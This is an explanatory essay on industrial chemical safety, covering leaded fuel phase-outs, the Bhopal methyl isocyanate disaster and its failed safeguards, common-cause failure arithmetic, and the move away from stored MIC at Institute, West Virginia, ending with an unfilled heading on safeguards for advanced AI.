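Refiners still had to prevent knock. They changed their refining processes and added other compounds, including aromatics, which include the carcinogen benzene. From 1979 American refiners also used MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether), which burns cleanly but dissolves easily in water. MTBE leaked from underground tanks and spread through groundwater much faster than the rest of the petrol, and people can taste it at a few parts per billion. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to shut contaminated wells that supplied about half its drinking water. California and other states banned MTBE, and by 2006 most American refiners had replaced it with ethanol.

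MTBE was a costly mistake, but there is only weak evidence that it harms people, compared with overwhelming evidence for lead. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* identifies additives containing manganese as a greater concern, since manganese, like lead, can damage the nervous system.

The lead already released is harder to deal with, since it does not break down. At their peak, emissions from leaded petrol raised the amount of lead in airborne particles to at least 100 times the natural level, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. Much of this lead settled in the soil beside busy roads, where children still pick it up on their hands. A ban in 1925 would have prevented nearly all of this contamination, but the United States delayed for sixty years, and the lead now has to be removed from each garden separately.

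### Small aircraft still use leaded fuel

The worldwide ban covers road vehicles but not piston-engine aircraft, which are mostly small private planes and trainers. About 175,000 of them fly in the United States. They produced 70 per cent of the country's lead emissions in 2017, according to Clarke (2023), a briefing on the EPA's finding that their emissions endanger public health.

Many of these engines could run on unleaded fuels already on sale, but the most powerful ones need a higher octane rating, and an engine failure in flight can kill everyone on board. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) concludes that no unleaded fuel can replace the leaded one under the same specification. Three high-octane candidates are in testing. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) reports that none of their makers supports mixing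 its fuel with a competitor's, so a pilot using one could land at an airport that sells only another. Each aircraft will also need new paperwork and a new fuel label, and some will need engine changes.

The plan aims to end the use of leaded fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, but it has no detailed schedule for the national change. Meanwhile, the law requires airports that take federal grants to keep selling leaded fuel until a safe replacement is widely available (FAA, 2026).

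Environmental groups consider this too slow. Earthjustice's *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) points out that regulators have already approved unleaded alternatives for nearly all piston aircraft. But approval alone has not changed what pilots buy. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that one San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering unleaded fuel.

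### When a ban is enough

Five conditions seem to have made the bans on white phosphorus matches and leaded petrol effective. Aviation fuel meets most of them, which helps show how much the missing one matters.

| Condition | White phosphorus matches | Leaded petrol | Leaded aviation fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identifiable source of the harm | Yes, in match factories | The largest of several | The largest left in US air |
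| Few producers | 16 US factories | A few makers of the additive | One supplier of the additive to the US |
| A workable substitute | Yes | Yes, after refinery changes | Disputed for the most powerful engines |
| A benefit separable from the harm | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Detectable violations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Blood lead fell steeply but not to zero, because old paint and other sources of lead remained. A ban is easier to enforce when there are few producers and inspectors can test the product in a laboratory, as they can with a match head or a fuel sample. The ban also has to cover all competing firms, or careful firms will lose business to those that take fewer precautions.

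Separability means that the useful property and the harmful one are distinct. White phosphorus was useful in matches because it ignited easily, and chemists could get the same easy ignition from a compound that did not rot the jaw. A miner's candle was different because the flame that lit the coal face also ignited the gas. A benefit may be separable long before anyone sells a good substitute. Red phosphorus made non-poisonous matches possible in the 1840s, but they needed a special striking surface, and many customers wanted matches that struck anywhere.

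These conditions come mainly from two successes, so they are a reasonable hypothesis, not a tested rule, though the phase-out of CFCs fits them fairly well. They help predict whether a ban would work, but not whether a government will adopt one. Leaded petrol arguably met most of them in 1925, when a handful of companies made the additive and chemists knew of alternatives. But governments lacked proof that it harmed the public, and the industry that sold the fuel controlled most of the research that might have provided it.

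Both bans also had narrow aims, each removing one poison but not the product's other hazards. A sesquisulphide match can burn down a house as easily as a white phosphorus one, because a match has to produce heat to be useful. Cars that run on unleaded petrol still crash and emit carbon dioxide.

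## Bhopal: many safeguards, all failing on one night

The pesticide plant at Bhopal, in central India, stored methyl isocyanate (MIC) in large tanks and relied on a series of safeguards to contain it. MIC is a colourless, poisonous liquid that attacks the eyes and lungs. The Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company, made it from phosgene and methylamine, then turned it into carbaryl, an insecticide sold as Sevin. MIC boils at 39°C, so it evaporates easily in a warm climate. Its vapour is twice as heavy as air and stays close to the ground, where people breathe it.

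### Why water was so dangerous

MIC reacts with water to release 3,700 British thermal units per pound of water (about 8.6 megajoules per kilogram), according to *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987). That is more than three times the heat needed to boil the same water away. Warm MIC molecules also join in threes to form a solid called a trimer. This reaction releases more heat and can run 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. Once the liquid gains heat faster than it can lose it, the reaction keeps speeding up.

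In December 1984 one of the plant's three tanks, number 610, held 41 tonnes of MIC. It also held far too much chloroform, because operators had run a distillation column too hot during the last production run in October. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, water entered the tank and heated the contents, and the hot chloroform broke down and released chloride, which corroded the steel. Iron from the steel then sped up the trimer reaction. The investigators estimated that 450 to 900 kilograms of water had entered and that the temperature had passed 200°C.

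### The night of 2 to 3 December

At about 9:30 in the evening, a worker began washing out pipes connected to the tanks. Nobody had inserted a slip blind, a metal plate that should have sealed off the rest of the system. At 11 o'clock the pressure in tank 610 read 10 pounds per square inch above atmospheric in the control room, about five times the reading forty minutes earlier. This was still within the normal range, so the operator did nothing. Half an hour later workers' eyes began to sting. They found a small leak, and the supervisor decided to deal with it after the tea break.

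Soon after midnight the pressure rose past the top of the gauge. An operator who went out to the tank heard rumbling and felt heat through its concrete cover. The safety valve opened, and gas poured from a 33-metre stack for about two hours. A light wind carried it over the crowded settlements beside the plant and over a railway station two kilometres away.

Most accounts put the release at about 40 tonnes, nearly everything in the tank. *It Happened 40 Years Ago* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) gives 28 tons. The lower figure is probably closer for MIC itself, since Ayres and Rohatgi calculate that about a third of it solidified and stayed in the tank.

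### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll range from about 2,000 to 30,000. The official toll was at first 2,153, according to IChemE's *Methyl Isocyanate Storage Tank Temperature Runaway*. By 1990 the state government had listed 3,818 dead (Peterson 2008, *Bhopal Plant Disaster*), and Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* gives a later official figure of 5,295. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* gives the highest figure, up to 30,000.

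These figures differ partly because they count different deaths. The low ones count people who died quickly, while the high ones add those who died years later of damaged lungs or other illnesses. Doctors can seldom prove that the gas caused a particular late death. Nobody knew how many people had lived in the shanty town next to the plant, and many survivors fled and never came back. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* notes that nobody assessed people's exposure at the time or monitored their health systematically afterwards.

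Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, a sum based partly on a disputed figure of 3,000 deaths. By October 2003 the authorities had paid 15,310 death claims. That many claims suggests the early counts were far too low, though a paid claim is not medical proof. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement.

### The safeguards one by one

**Refrigeration** kept the MIC near 0°C so that any reaction would start slowly. Managers shut the unit down in June 1984, and the tank then sat at 15 to 20°C. The plant later used the unit's coolant elsewhere. Ayres and Rohatgi think managers wanted to save electricity. JPT's *Bhopal*, by a former Union Carbide employee, says the shutdown was a safety measure, because the pump that sent MIC through the unit had leaky seals.

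Refrigeration alone would probably not have stopped the reaction. If the unit's 30-ton rating means tons of refrigeration, the unit could remove about 105 kilowatts of heat. At that rate, it would have needed 10 to 20 hours to remove the heat from the water's reaction in the tank, even without the trimer reaction. But a tank that started near freezing would have given the operators much more time.

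**The temperature alarm** was set to go off at 11°C. Without refrigeration the tank was always warmer than that, so staff disconnected the alarm instead of setting it higher. The temperature gauge in the control room only went up to 25°C. A working alarm could have warned the operators well before midnight, but that would have helped only if they could cool or empty the tank.

**The spare tank**, number 619, was meant to receive MIC from a tank in trouble. Its gauge showed it about a fifth full, although it held less than a tonne. Ayres and Rohatgi say that nobody opened the connecting valve, while Peterson says that workers tried to transfer the liquid and failed. A transfer early in the evening might have helped, but by midnight it could have spread the reaction to the spare tank.

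**The scrubber** was an 18-metre tower in which caustic soda trickled down and neutralized rising gas. Accounts of its state that night conflict. Broughton reports that it had been off for three weeks, and HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* says that staff tried to switch it on but it was not ready to run. According to the company's investigation, it was on standby, and a supervisor started its pumps. The meter showed no flow, but later evidence suggested that the caustic soda had flowed. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) adds that the liquid was still warm the next morning, a sign that it had neutralized some gas.

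Whether the scrubber was on matters more for assigning blame than for explaining the deaths. Ayres and Rohatgi give two different capacities for it, about eight tonnes an hour and 86 kilograms an hour. If 28 tonnes escaped over two hours, the average flow was 14 tonnes an hour, more than either capacity. JPT estimates that the gas flowed through it at four or five times the design rate, too fast to mix properly with the liquid.

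**The flare**, a tower that burned waste gas, was out of service because workers had removed a corroded length of pipe and not replaced it. Peterson says they removed it a few weeks before the leak, and HSE says three months. Experts disagree about how much the flare could have helped. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, thinks a lit flare could have greatly reduced the harm and might have prevented it. Ayres and Rohatgi think the flare was too small for such a leak and that lighting it would have caused a violent explosion.

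**The water curtain** was a set of sprays for knocking down escaping gas. It reached 12 to 15 metres, less than half the height of the stack, because its designers had expected spills at ground level.

An operator sounded the **public warning siren** at about 12:50. Staff turned off the part audible outside the plant after five minutes, as their procedures required, and did not turn it back on until 2:30. The plant manager learned of the leak from the city magistrate. Four buses kept for evacuations never left the site.

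A better warning might have saved more lives than any of the equipment. A wet cloth over the nose and mouth gives some protection from MIC, and India's chief investigator, Srinivas Varadarajan, thought this advice alone could have averted most of the deaths and injuries. Residents did not know it, and many ran out of their houses into the gas. According to JPT, the workers on duty all survived because they could tell which way the wind was blowing and chose their escape route accordingly. The comparison is not exact, since the workers were also awake and trained, but it shows how much basic information could help.

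### Accident or sabotage?

Union Carbide maintains that someone deliberately put the water in the tank. Its consultants, Arthur D. Little, pointed to a missing pressure gauge, a running hose and altered log sheets, and argued that a disgruntled worker had connected a hose directly to the tank. JPT accepts this theory, mainly because calculations suggest that water from the pipe washing could not have reached the tank. The water would have had to climb seven metres and travel about 150 metres through pipes, past valves that should have been closed. Investigators who drilled into the pipe two months later found no water.

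Varadarajan rejected the sabotage theory in the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. He said a little water and a trace of iron could have started the reaction, and that the company's own manuals at the plant did not mention the danger of water. The plant's manager thought sabotage would have been easy but conceded there was "no direct evidence" of it, according to *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* notes that the consultant who made the fullest case for sabotage had belonged to Union Carbide's investigation team, so he was hardly independent, though that does not make his calculations wrong.

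Macleod describes two further theories, that water seeped in slowly over several weeks and that a worker confused a water hose with a nitrogen hose. She concludes that it is too late to be sure. The company argued in 1985 that no safety system can guard against malice. But sabotage would explain only how the water got in. The refrigeration, scrubber and flare were meant to deal with a reaction whatever its cause, and sabotage was not the reason they were out of action.

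### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose a plant has three safeguards and each fails 1 time in 10 when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that disables all of them, such as a power cut. That cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and each safeguard also fails independently with probability 0.09. The chance that all three fail is then about 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or 1 in 93, which is almost eleven times what it would be if all their failures were independent.

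Engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a safeguard's failures that come from the shared cause. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, the chance that all fail is about β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
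| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

A fourth safeguard barely helps, and adding more can't bring the risk below 1 in 100. Halving β to 0.05 helps much more, cutting the chance of total failure with three safeguards to 1 in 171. After the first two or three safeguards, an engineer usually gains more by separating them than by adding another.

Bloch (2019), in *MIC Storage System Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, applied similar reasoning to the Bhopal design. He considered one scenario, a leak of cooling water into an MIC tank. If every safeguard in the design is treated as independent, the tank is estimated to burst about once in 100 trillion years. When Bloch counted only the safeguards that were independent and able to handle such a leak, the estimate rose to once in ten years.

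Much of the difference came from a single pump, which circulated MIC through the refrigeration unit and also moved it out of the tank. The pump failed several times a year, and each failure defeated seven safeguards. The tank warmed up and set off the temperature alarm, which stayed on until someone repaired the pump, so it could not signal that water had also got in. Bloch's second figure is deliberately pessimistic, since he gave no credit to any safeguard, including the safety valve. Even if he was too pessimistic by a factor of a million, the estimate on paper was still too optimistic by a factor of ten million.

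### What the safeguards had in common

At Bhopal, β was much higher than a tenth, mainly because the plant was short of money. Indian farmers had turned to cheaper pesticides, and by late 1984 the plant was running at about a fifth of capacity. According to Peterson, managers cut each shift in the MIC unit from three supervisors and twelve workers to one supervisor and six workers. The better-trained staff left for other jobs. Macleod describes a cost-saving programme in 1983 that made deep cuts in staffing, maintenance and training. The same cuts therefore weakened the pumps, the gauges, the flare and the staff who operated them. The gauges were wrong so often that, according to Ayres and Rohatgi, the night shift assumed the first high readings were faulty too.

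A single mistaken belief could also lead staff to relax every precaution at once. Production of MIC stopped on 23 October, and Union Carbide planned to sell or dismantle the plant. Staff seem to have assumed that the danger ended with production, although 41 tonnes of MIC were still in tank 610.

*The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) also traces a chain of physical causes. Union Carbide's standards called for stainless steel, because rust makes MIC form trimer. To save money, the builders used ordinary carbon steel for the vent pipes and relied on a steady flow of nitrogen to keep out moist air. Later the transfer pumps proved unreliable, so operators closed the vent valves and used nitrogen pressure to push MIC out of the tanks. This interrupted the flow of nitrogen through the vent pipes, which rusted and clogged with trimer. Workers then had to wash out the pipes with water,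 which should never have been near the tanks.

Inspection might have caught some of this. In 1982 three visiting Union Carbide experts reported leaking valves and cleaning without slip blinds, and the works manager later said the plant had corrected everything. The state had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories. The two based in Bhopal each had to visit more than 400 factories a year by public transport.

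### Can extra safeguards cause accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, the year of the disaster. He argued that in some technologies the parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, and failures spread too quickly for anyone to stop them. In such a system, an added safeguard is one more part that can fail or interfere with the others. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where the builders added zirconium late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece of it came loose and blocked the coolant, and the reactor partly melted.

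Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, found similar cases in the history of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes the bombers that the US Air Force kept circling over its radar base at Thule, in Greenland. If the base fell silent, a bomber's crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or its communications had failed. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, Sagan argues, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

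In a 2004 article on nuclear security, Sagan also described two ways people may respond to redundancy. People who know that others are keeping watch may watch less carefully. Organizations may also offset the added safety by taking more risks, as mine owners did with Davy's lamp.

Both effects fit Bhopal. JPT suggests that different people switched off different safeguards at different times, each trusting the remaining safeguards to be enough, and that perhaps nobody knew that all of them were off. The nitrogen system was originally a safeguard against fire, and engineers felt able to use cheaper pipes because it was there.

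Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful about redundancy. In the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which had few serious accidents even though their work was dangerous. On a carrier, several people watch each landing from different positions, and even a junior sailor can stop it. Much of the redundancy comes from trained people who check one another and have the authority to act.

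Sagan replied that few organizations put safety so far ahead of their other goals, and that some good records owe a lot to luck. Bhopal cannot settle this argument, because the plant had lost nearly everything the Berkeley group considered necessary. Perrow himself did not count it as a normal accident and blamed managers who had not tried very hard to be safe. Bhopal is better evidence that safeguards decay together when an organization stops paying for them than that safeguards make a well-run plant more dangerous.

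### New laws in the United States

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, after Bhopal and a smaller leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. The act required companies to tell local communities about their hazardous chemicals and help plan for emergencies, which nobody had done in Bhopal.

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 went further and directed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to write a standard for managing dangerous chemical processes, which it issued in 1992. Several of the standard's 14 elements address failures seen at Bhopal. Companies must analyse what could go wrong, train their workers, keep critical equipment in repair, and review changes to equipment and procedures. Under this standard, shutting off the refrigeration would have required a review. The law also led the Environmental Protection Agency to require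 risk management plans, which companies must update every five years. It also created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents.

These rules can reduce β because they make someone look at all the safeguards together. But the National Research Council observes that people doing this kind of safety management generally take the hazard as given, so they do not start by asking whether a plant could store less of the chemical.

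### Did the industry's own programme work?

Canadian chemical producers started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part. They promised to follow codes on matters such as process safety, pollution and communication with neighbours, but the association did little to punish those that fell short.

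The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used emissions data for about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, which companies had to publish under the 1986 right-to-know law. After allowing for differences in size and industry, they found that members had reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members. They attributed this to the lack of any real penalty, which let firms benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work.

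King and Lenox measured pollution, though, not accidents like Bhopal. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published separate studies of pollution and accidents, using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent but cut its accidents by roughly 70 per cent.

Firms chose whether to join the association, so both estimates depend on how well the economists corrected for differences between members and non-members. The size of the effect on accidents is therefore uncertain. But the contrast is plausible, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

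## Removing the chemical instead of guarding it: the plant at Institute, West Virginia

On 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough, in eastern England, and killed 28 of the 72 people there. The works made an ingredient of nylon. In one step, a row of six reactors bubbled compressed air through hot cyclohexane, which is about as flammable as petrol. Two months earlier, staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor, so they took it out and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. Nobody calculated whether the pipe would hold, and the only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor. The official inquiry concluded that this pipe had probably burst, though some experts thought another pipe had failed first.

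One lesson was that engineers should check changes to a plant more carefully. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, drew another in a 1978 article called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He argued that engineers should try to avoid hazards instead of controlling them, above all by keeping smaller amounts of dangerous material on site.

The Flixborough reactors held about 145 tonnes of cyclohexane at 155°C. They needed so much because only about 6 per cent of the liquid reacted on each pass. A process that converted more each time could have made the same amount of product with far less liquid. The pipe might still have burst, but the cloud would have been smaller.

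### Kletz's four methods

Engineers usually divide inherently safer design into four methods. The simplest is to use less of the dangerous substance. At La Porte, Texas, DuPont once made methyl isocyanate (MIC), the gas that escaped at Bhopal, and fed it almost immediately into the next reaction. The pipes held only a little MIC at any time, and the plant stored none.

Another method is to substitute a less dangerous substance. Some oil refineries use sulphuric acid instead of hydrogen fluoride to make a high-octane ingredient of petrol. Both burn skin, but hydrogen fluoride can also spread as a toxic cloud.

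Engineers can also use milder conditions. Ammonia kept as a cold liquid at normal pressure leaks more slowly through a hole than warm ammonia under high pressure. But this protection lasts only while the ammonia stays cold, and at Bhopal the MIC warmed up after managers shut off the refrigeration.

Finally, engineers can simplify a plant so that fewer parts can fail. Each reactor at Flixborough stood about 14 inches lower than the one before, so the cyclohexane flowed downhill without pumps. But the temporary pipe needed a bend to connect reactors at different heights, and the pressure tended to make it buckle there.

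### How Institute came to depend on MIC

From 1961, Bhopal's sister plant at Institute, West Virginia, made the insecticide carbaryl without MIC, by combining naphthol with phosgene and then adding methylamine. In 1978, the year of Kletz's article, Union Carbide replaced this process with one that used MIC. According to the National Research Council, the company switched because the old process was highly corrosive, produced a lot of waste and had a lower yield. The change raised the share of naphthol that became carbaryl from 86 to 92 per cent.

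The plant had been making MIC for other pesticides since 1966. Carbaryl production now became the largest use of MIC, and by 1978 the plant could make 42 million pounds (about 19,000 tonnes) of it a year.

Union Carbide stopped production at Institute after Bhopal and restarted it in 1985. Soon afterwards a leak of another chemical, aldicarb oxime, sent about 100 people to hospital. Later owners continued to make and store MIC at the plant. They considered other processes but did not adopt them.

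### The explosion of August 2008

By 2008 the plant belonged to Bayer CropScience, a subsidiary of Germany's Bayer. On the night of 28 August, workers were restarting a unit that made the pesticide methomyl after a long shutdown for maintenance. A runaway reaction burst a pressure vessel, killing two workers and injuring eight. The explosion threw the 5,000-pound vessel up to 50 feet through pipes and other equipment, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses*.

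A tank holding 6.8 tons of MIC stood about 70 feet from the explosion. Debris hit the steel shield around it, but the tank escaped serious damage. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates such accidents, concluded that the exploding vessel might have torn the tank or its vent pipe if it had flown toward the tank and hit the top of the shield. The tank was in danger because it stood near that vessel. The National Academies Press notes that making and storing MIC played no part in causing the accident.

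The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) attributes the explosion to multiple deficiencies during a lengthy startup. Bayer had restarted the unit too early, under pressure to resume production, according to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*. Operators had too little training and did not follow the written procedures. The Center for Public Integrity's *Multiple safety failures identified in chemical explosion* adds that the MIC monitors near the vessel were not working and that Bayer took more than ten minutes to alert the emergency services. Neighbours would have depended on the monitors and a prompt alert if the tank had leaked.

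### Why Bayer gave up MIC

In August 2009 Bayer announced it would cut MIC storage at Institute by 80 per cent and stop storing any above ground. It did this mainly by giving up methomyl and another pesticide, carbofuran, which had needed the above-ground tank. A year later it agreed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to phase out aldicarb, a highly toxic pesticide also made with MIC. In January 2011 Bayer said some of these products were no longer economically viable, but it still planned to make MIC until mid-2012.

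Local residents sued in February to stop the restart, and a judge temporarily blocked it. He found it "remarkable" that Bayer still had many safety measures to complete when, without his order, it would have been making MIC within seven days. The court's independent expert, the chemical engineer Sam Mannan, then judged the risk "very low". The National Research Council reports that he based this on two scenarios, a 5-millimetre leak in a condenser tube and deliberate sabotage. His estimate is therefore reliable only if those two scenarios cover the main risks.

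Four days after Mannan delivered his report, Bayer announced that it would not restart production, because the delays meant it would probably miss the 2011 growing season. MIC production at Institute ended because of a lawsuit, the withdrawal of a pesticide and weak profits, and Bayer had not found a safer way to make the same products.

### Comparing the alternatives

Congress had paid for a study of whether the plant could use or store less MIC, and the National Research Council published it in 2012, after production had ended. Bayer told the council's committee it knew of 29 ways to make MIC and had examined four alternatives more closely. The council compared these alternatives with the process at Institute and with the old way of making carbaryl.

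| Process | Main advantage | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide's, used at Institute | MIC that is 99.9 per cent pure | Uses phosgene; stores liquid MIC |
| DuPont's | No phosgene, and no stored MIC if the plant can use it as a gas | Uses carbon monoxide; less pure MIC |
| Cyanate, used in Asia | No phosgene | Needs some storage; about 1.5 kg of solid waste per kg of MIC |
| Bayer's, used in Germany until 2002 | No phosgene or chlorine | Large amounts of phenol to recover |
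| Enichem's, from a European firm | Can avoid phosgene | Phenol to recycle or discard |
| The old carbaryl process | No MIC | Uses phosgene; corrosive; more waste |

None of these processes is best on every hazard. DuPont's comes closest to Kletz's ideal, but the impurities in its MIC could cause problems in aldicarb. Aldicarb's manufacturer bound it to gypsum particles to protect farmers from toxic dust, and impure MIC could spoil the coating and make the granules clump in farmers' equipment. A change that made the plant's neighbours safer could therefore have caused trouble for farmers.

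The committee could not determine which process was best overall. None of the alternatives had been run at the scale of the Institute plant's process, and the company's records included undated handwritten notes. A full analysis of one alternative typically costs millions of dollars. The committee also noted that giving up such pesticides altogether would remove the danger of making them but could lead to crop losses and higher food prices.

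### When a smaller stock means more deliveries

Suppose a factory uses 1,000 tonnes of a toxic liquid a year. It can keep a 100-tonne tank and fill it 10 times a year, or keep a 10-tonne tank and fill it 100 times. Assume either tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing its full contents, and each delivery has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its load. These figures are invented to show how tank size changes the balance of risk between storage and delivery.

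| | 100-tonne tank | 10-tonne tank |
|---|---|---|
| Largest spill | 100 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Chance of a spill each year | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 909 |
| Average amount spilled per year | 20 kg | 11 kg |
| Share of spills that happen during deliveries | 1 in 2 | 10 in 11 |

The smaller tank makes spills about five and a half times as frequent, so it reduces total harm only if a 100-tonne spill does more than five and a half times as much harm as a 10-tonne spill. That is likely for a toxic gas, because a large cloud can reach homes that a small one would not. But people along the delivery route face ten times as many spills, each a tenth of the size, and they may get no benefit from the smaller tank.

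Cutting stocks does not always have this effect. Workers at Institute had moved MIC every day from the main store to the above-ground tank, so removing that tank also ended those transfers.

The owners of the Flixborough works nearly made the opposite mistake. They rebuilt the plant to use phenol and hydrogen instead of cyclohexane and air. To make the hydrogen, they proposed to store 1,200 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas, more than eight times the weight of cyclohexane in the old reactors, but the government's safety inspectors objected.

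### Should the law make companies look for safer methods?

In March 2024 the EPA ordered refineries and chemical plants with the most hazardous processes to analyse safer technologies. A group of 662 plants also had to assess whether these technologies were practicable and make at least one improvement. The group consisted of refineries using hydrogen fluoride, plants with a recent accident, and plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant. The improvement did not have to be inherently safer. A plant could instead build a blast wall, or use a combination of alarms and procedures that gave at least as much protection.

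The agency adopted an earlier requirement to analyse safer technologies in 2017 and withdrew it in 2019. In February 2026 it proposed to withdraw the new one for existing plants and keep the analysis only for new processes. The proposal would also remove workers' new authority to stop work when they see an imminent danger (Mills and Brogdon, 2026, *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*).

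EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) rests much of the agency's case on cost. The analyses and improvements would cost those 662 plants about $209 million a year. Accidents at such plants did an average of $278 million of damage a year from 2014 to 2023, so the requirements would have to prevent three-quarters of that damage to pay for themselves, and the agency knows of no evidence that they would.

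But this calculation leaves out some kinds of damage, and it gives almost no weight to disasters that did not happen in those ten years. A rule that prevented a $10 billion disaster expected once a century would save $100 million a year on average, but most ten-year records would show none of that benefit.

The EPA also argues that a new process can bring unforeseen hazards, and that layers of ordinary safeguards may protect people just as well. It cites the National Research Council's view that the best time to choose a safer process is early in the design. This is a better reason to be strict with new plants than to exempt existing ones, which hold most of the dangerous chemicals today. The agency expects owners to switch voluntarily when practicable, but successive owners at Institute studied alternatives and kept essentially the same MIC process from 1966 until MIC production there ended.

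Both sides cite accident figures. According to the EPA, reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of registered facilities also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, so accidents per facility fell by about 41 per cent. The agency adds that at least 72 per cent of the 662 plants had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023.

The same data also support targeting those plants. They made up less than 6 per cent of facilities in 2023 but had 35 of the 81 accidents, about twelve times as many per facility as the rest. The comparison is partly circular, since some plants were in the group because of a past accident.

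Opponents emphasize the total harm. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), submitted for a dozen groups, counts more than 20,150 people who were injured or needed medical treatment from 2004 to 2025, and 764,019 who had to evacuate or take shelter. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* reports 113 deaths and over 2,800 incidents since 2004. That averages about one incident every three days, while the comments give a rate of one every other day. These totals show that the problem is serious, but they don't measure how much of it the 2024 rule would prevent.

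SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest, reports that accidents releasing dangerous chemicals rose by 57 per cent between 2021 and 2025. This is a reason not to assume that accidents are still declining, though it does not necessarily contradict the EPA's figures, which cover 2014 to 2023.

New Jersey has required similar analyses for years, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether such rules work. In 2019 the EPA concluded that accident rates were no lower in places with these rules than in the country as a whole. In 2022 it decided, probably rightly, that New Jersey's refineries and chemical plants had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion.

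The disagreement is sharpest over hydrogen fluoride, which the EPA describes as lethal at 30 parts per million. Refineries have successfully used alternatives, but converting a unit can cost from $50 million to $900 million. The agency found that six of the 43 refineries using hydrogen fluoride accounted for 89 per cent of the accident costs, and concluded that most were managing the risk well. But past accident costs are little help in judging the risk of a very large release. Opponents point to the Philadelphia refinery that exploded in 2019, whose operator had estimated in its risk plan that, in the worst case, a toxic cloud could travel more than seven miles and affect over a million people.

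The public comment period closed on 11 May 2026. In August Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026), but the EPA had apparently not issued one by early December. Until it does, the 2024 requirements remain law, and plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply with most of them.

### What removal achieves and what it costs

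Removing MIC from Institute came much closer to a single fix than guarding it did. A plant without MIC cannot release it, however badly its managers train people or maintain equipment. The 80 per cent cut in storage was a weaker measure because the remaining MIC still needed all the usual safeguards, but it limited how much could escape if those safeguards all failed, which another alarm would not have done.

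To remove MIC from Institute, Bayer gave up several products and announced the closure of the plant in Georgia that turned aldicarb into granules. Manufacturers in Asia still make MIC, and if they took over some of Institute's business, part of the danger moved to the people living near their plants. A company that wants to remove a chemical but keep its product has to pay for a new process and learn to manage the hazards of that process.

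Removing a chemical also protects people only from that chemical. In November 2014, a leak of methyl mercaptan, another pesticide ingredient, killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, which stored no MIC.

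## The safeguards on advanced AI and how they can fail together

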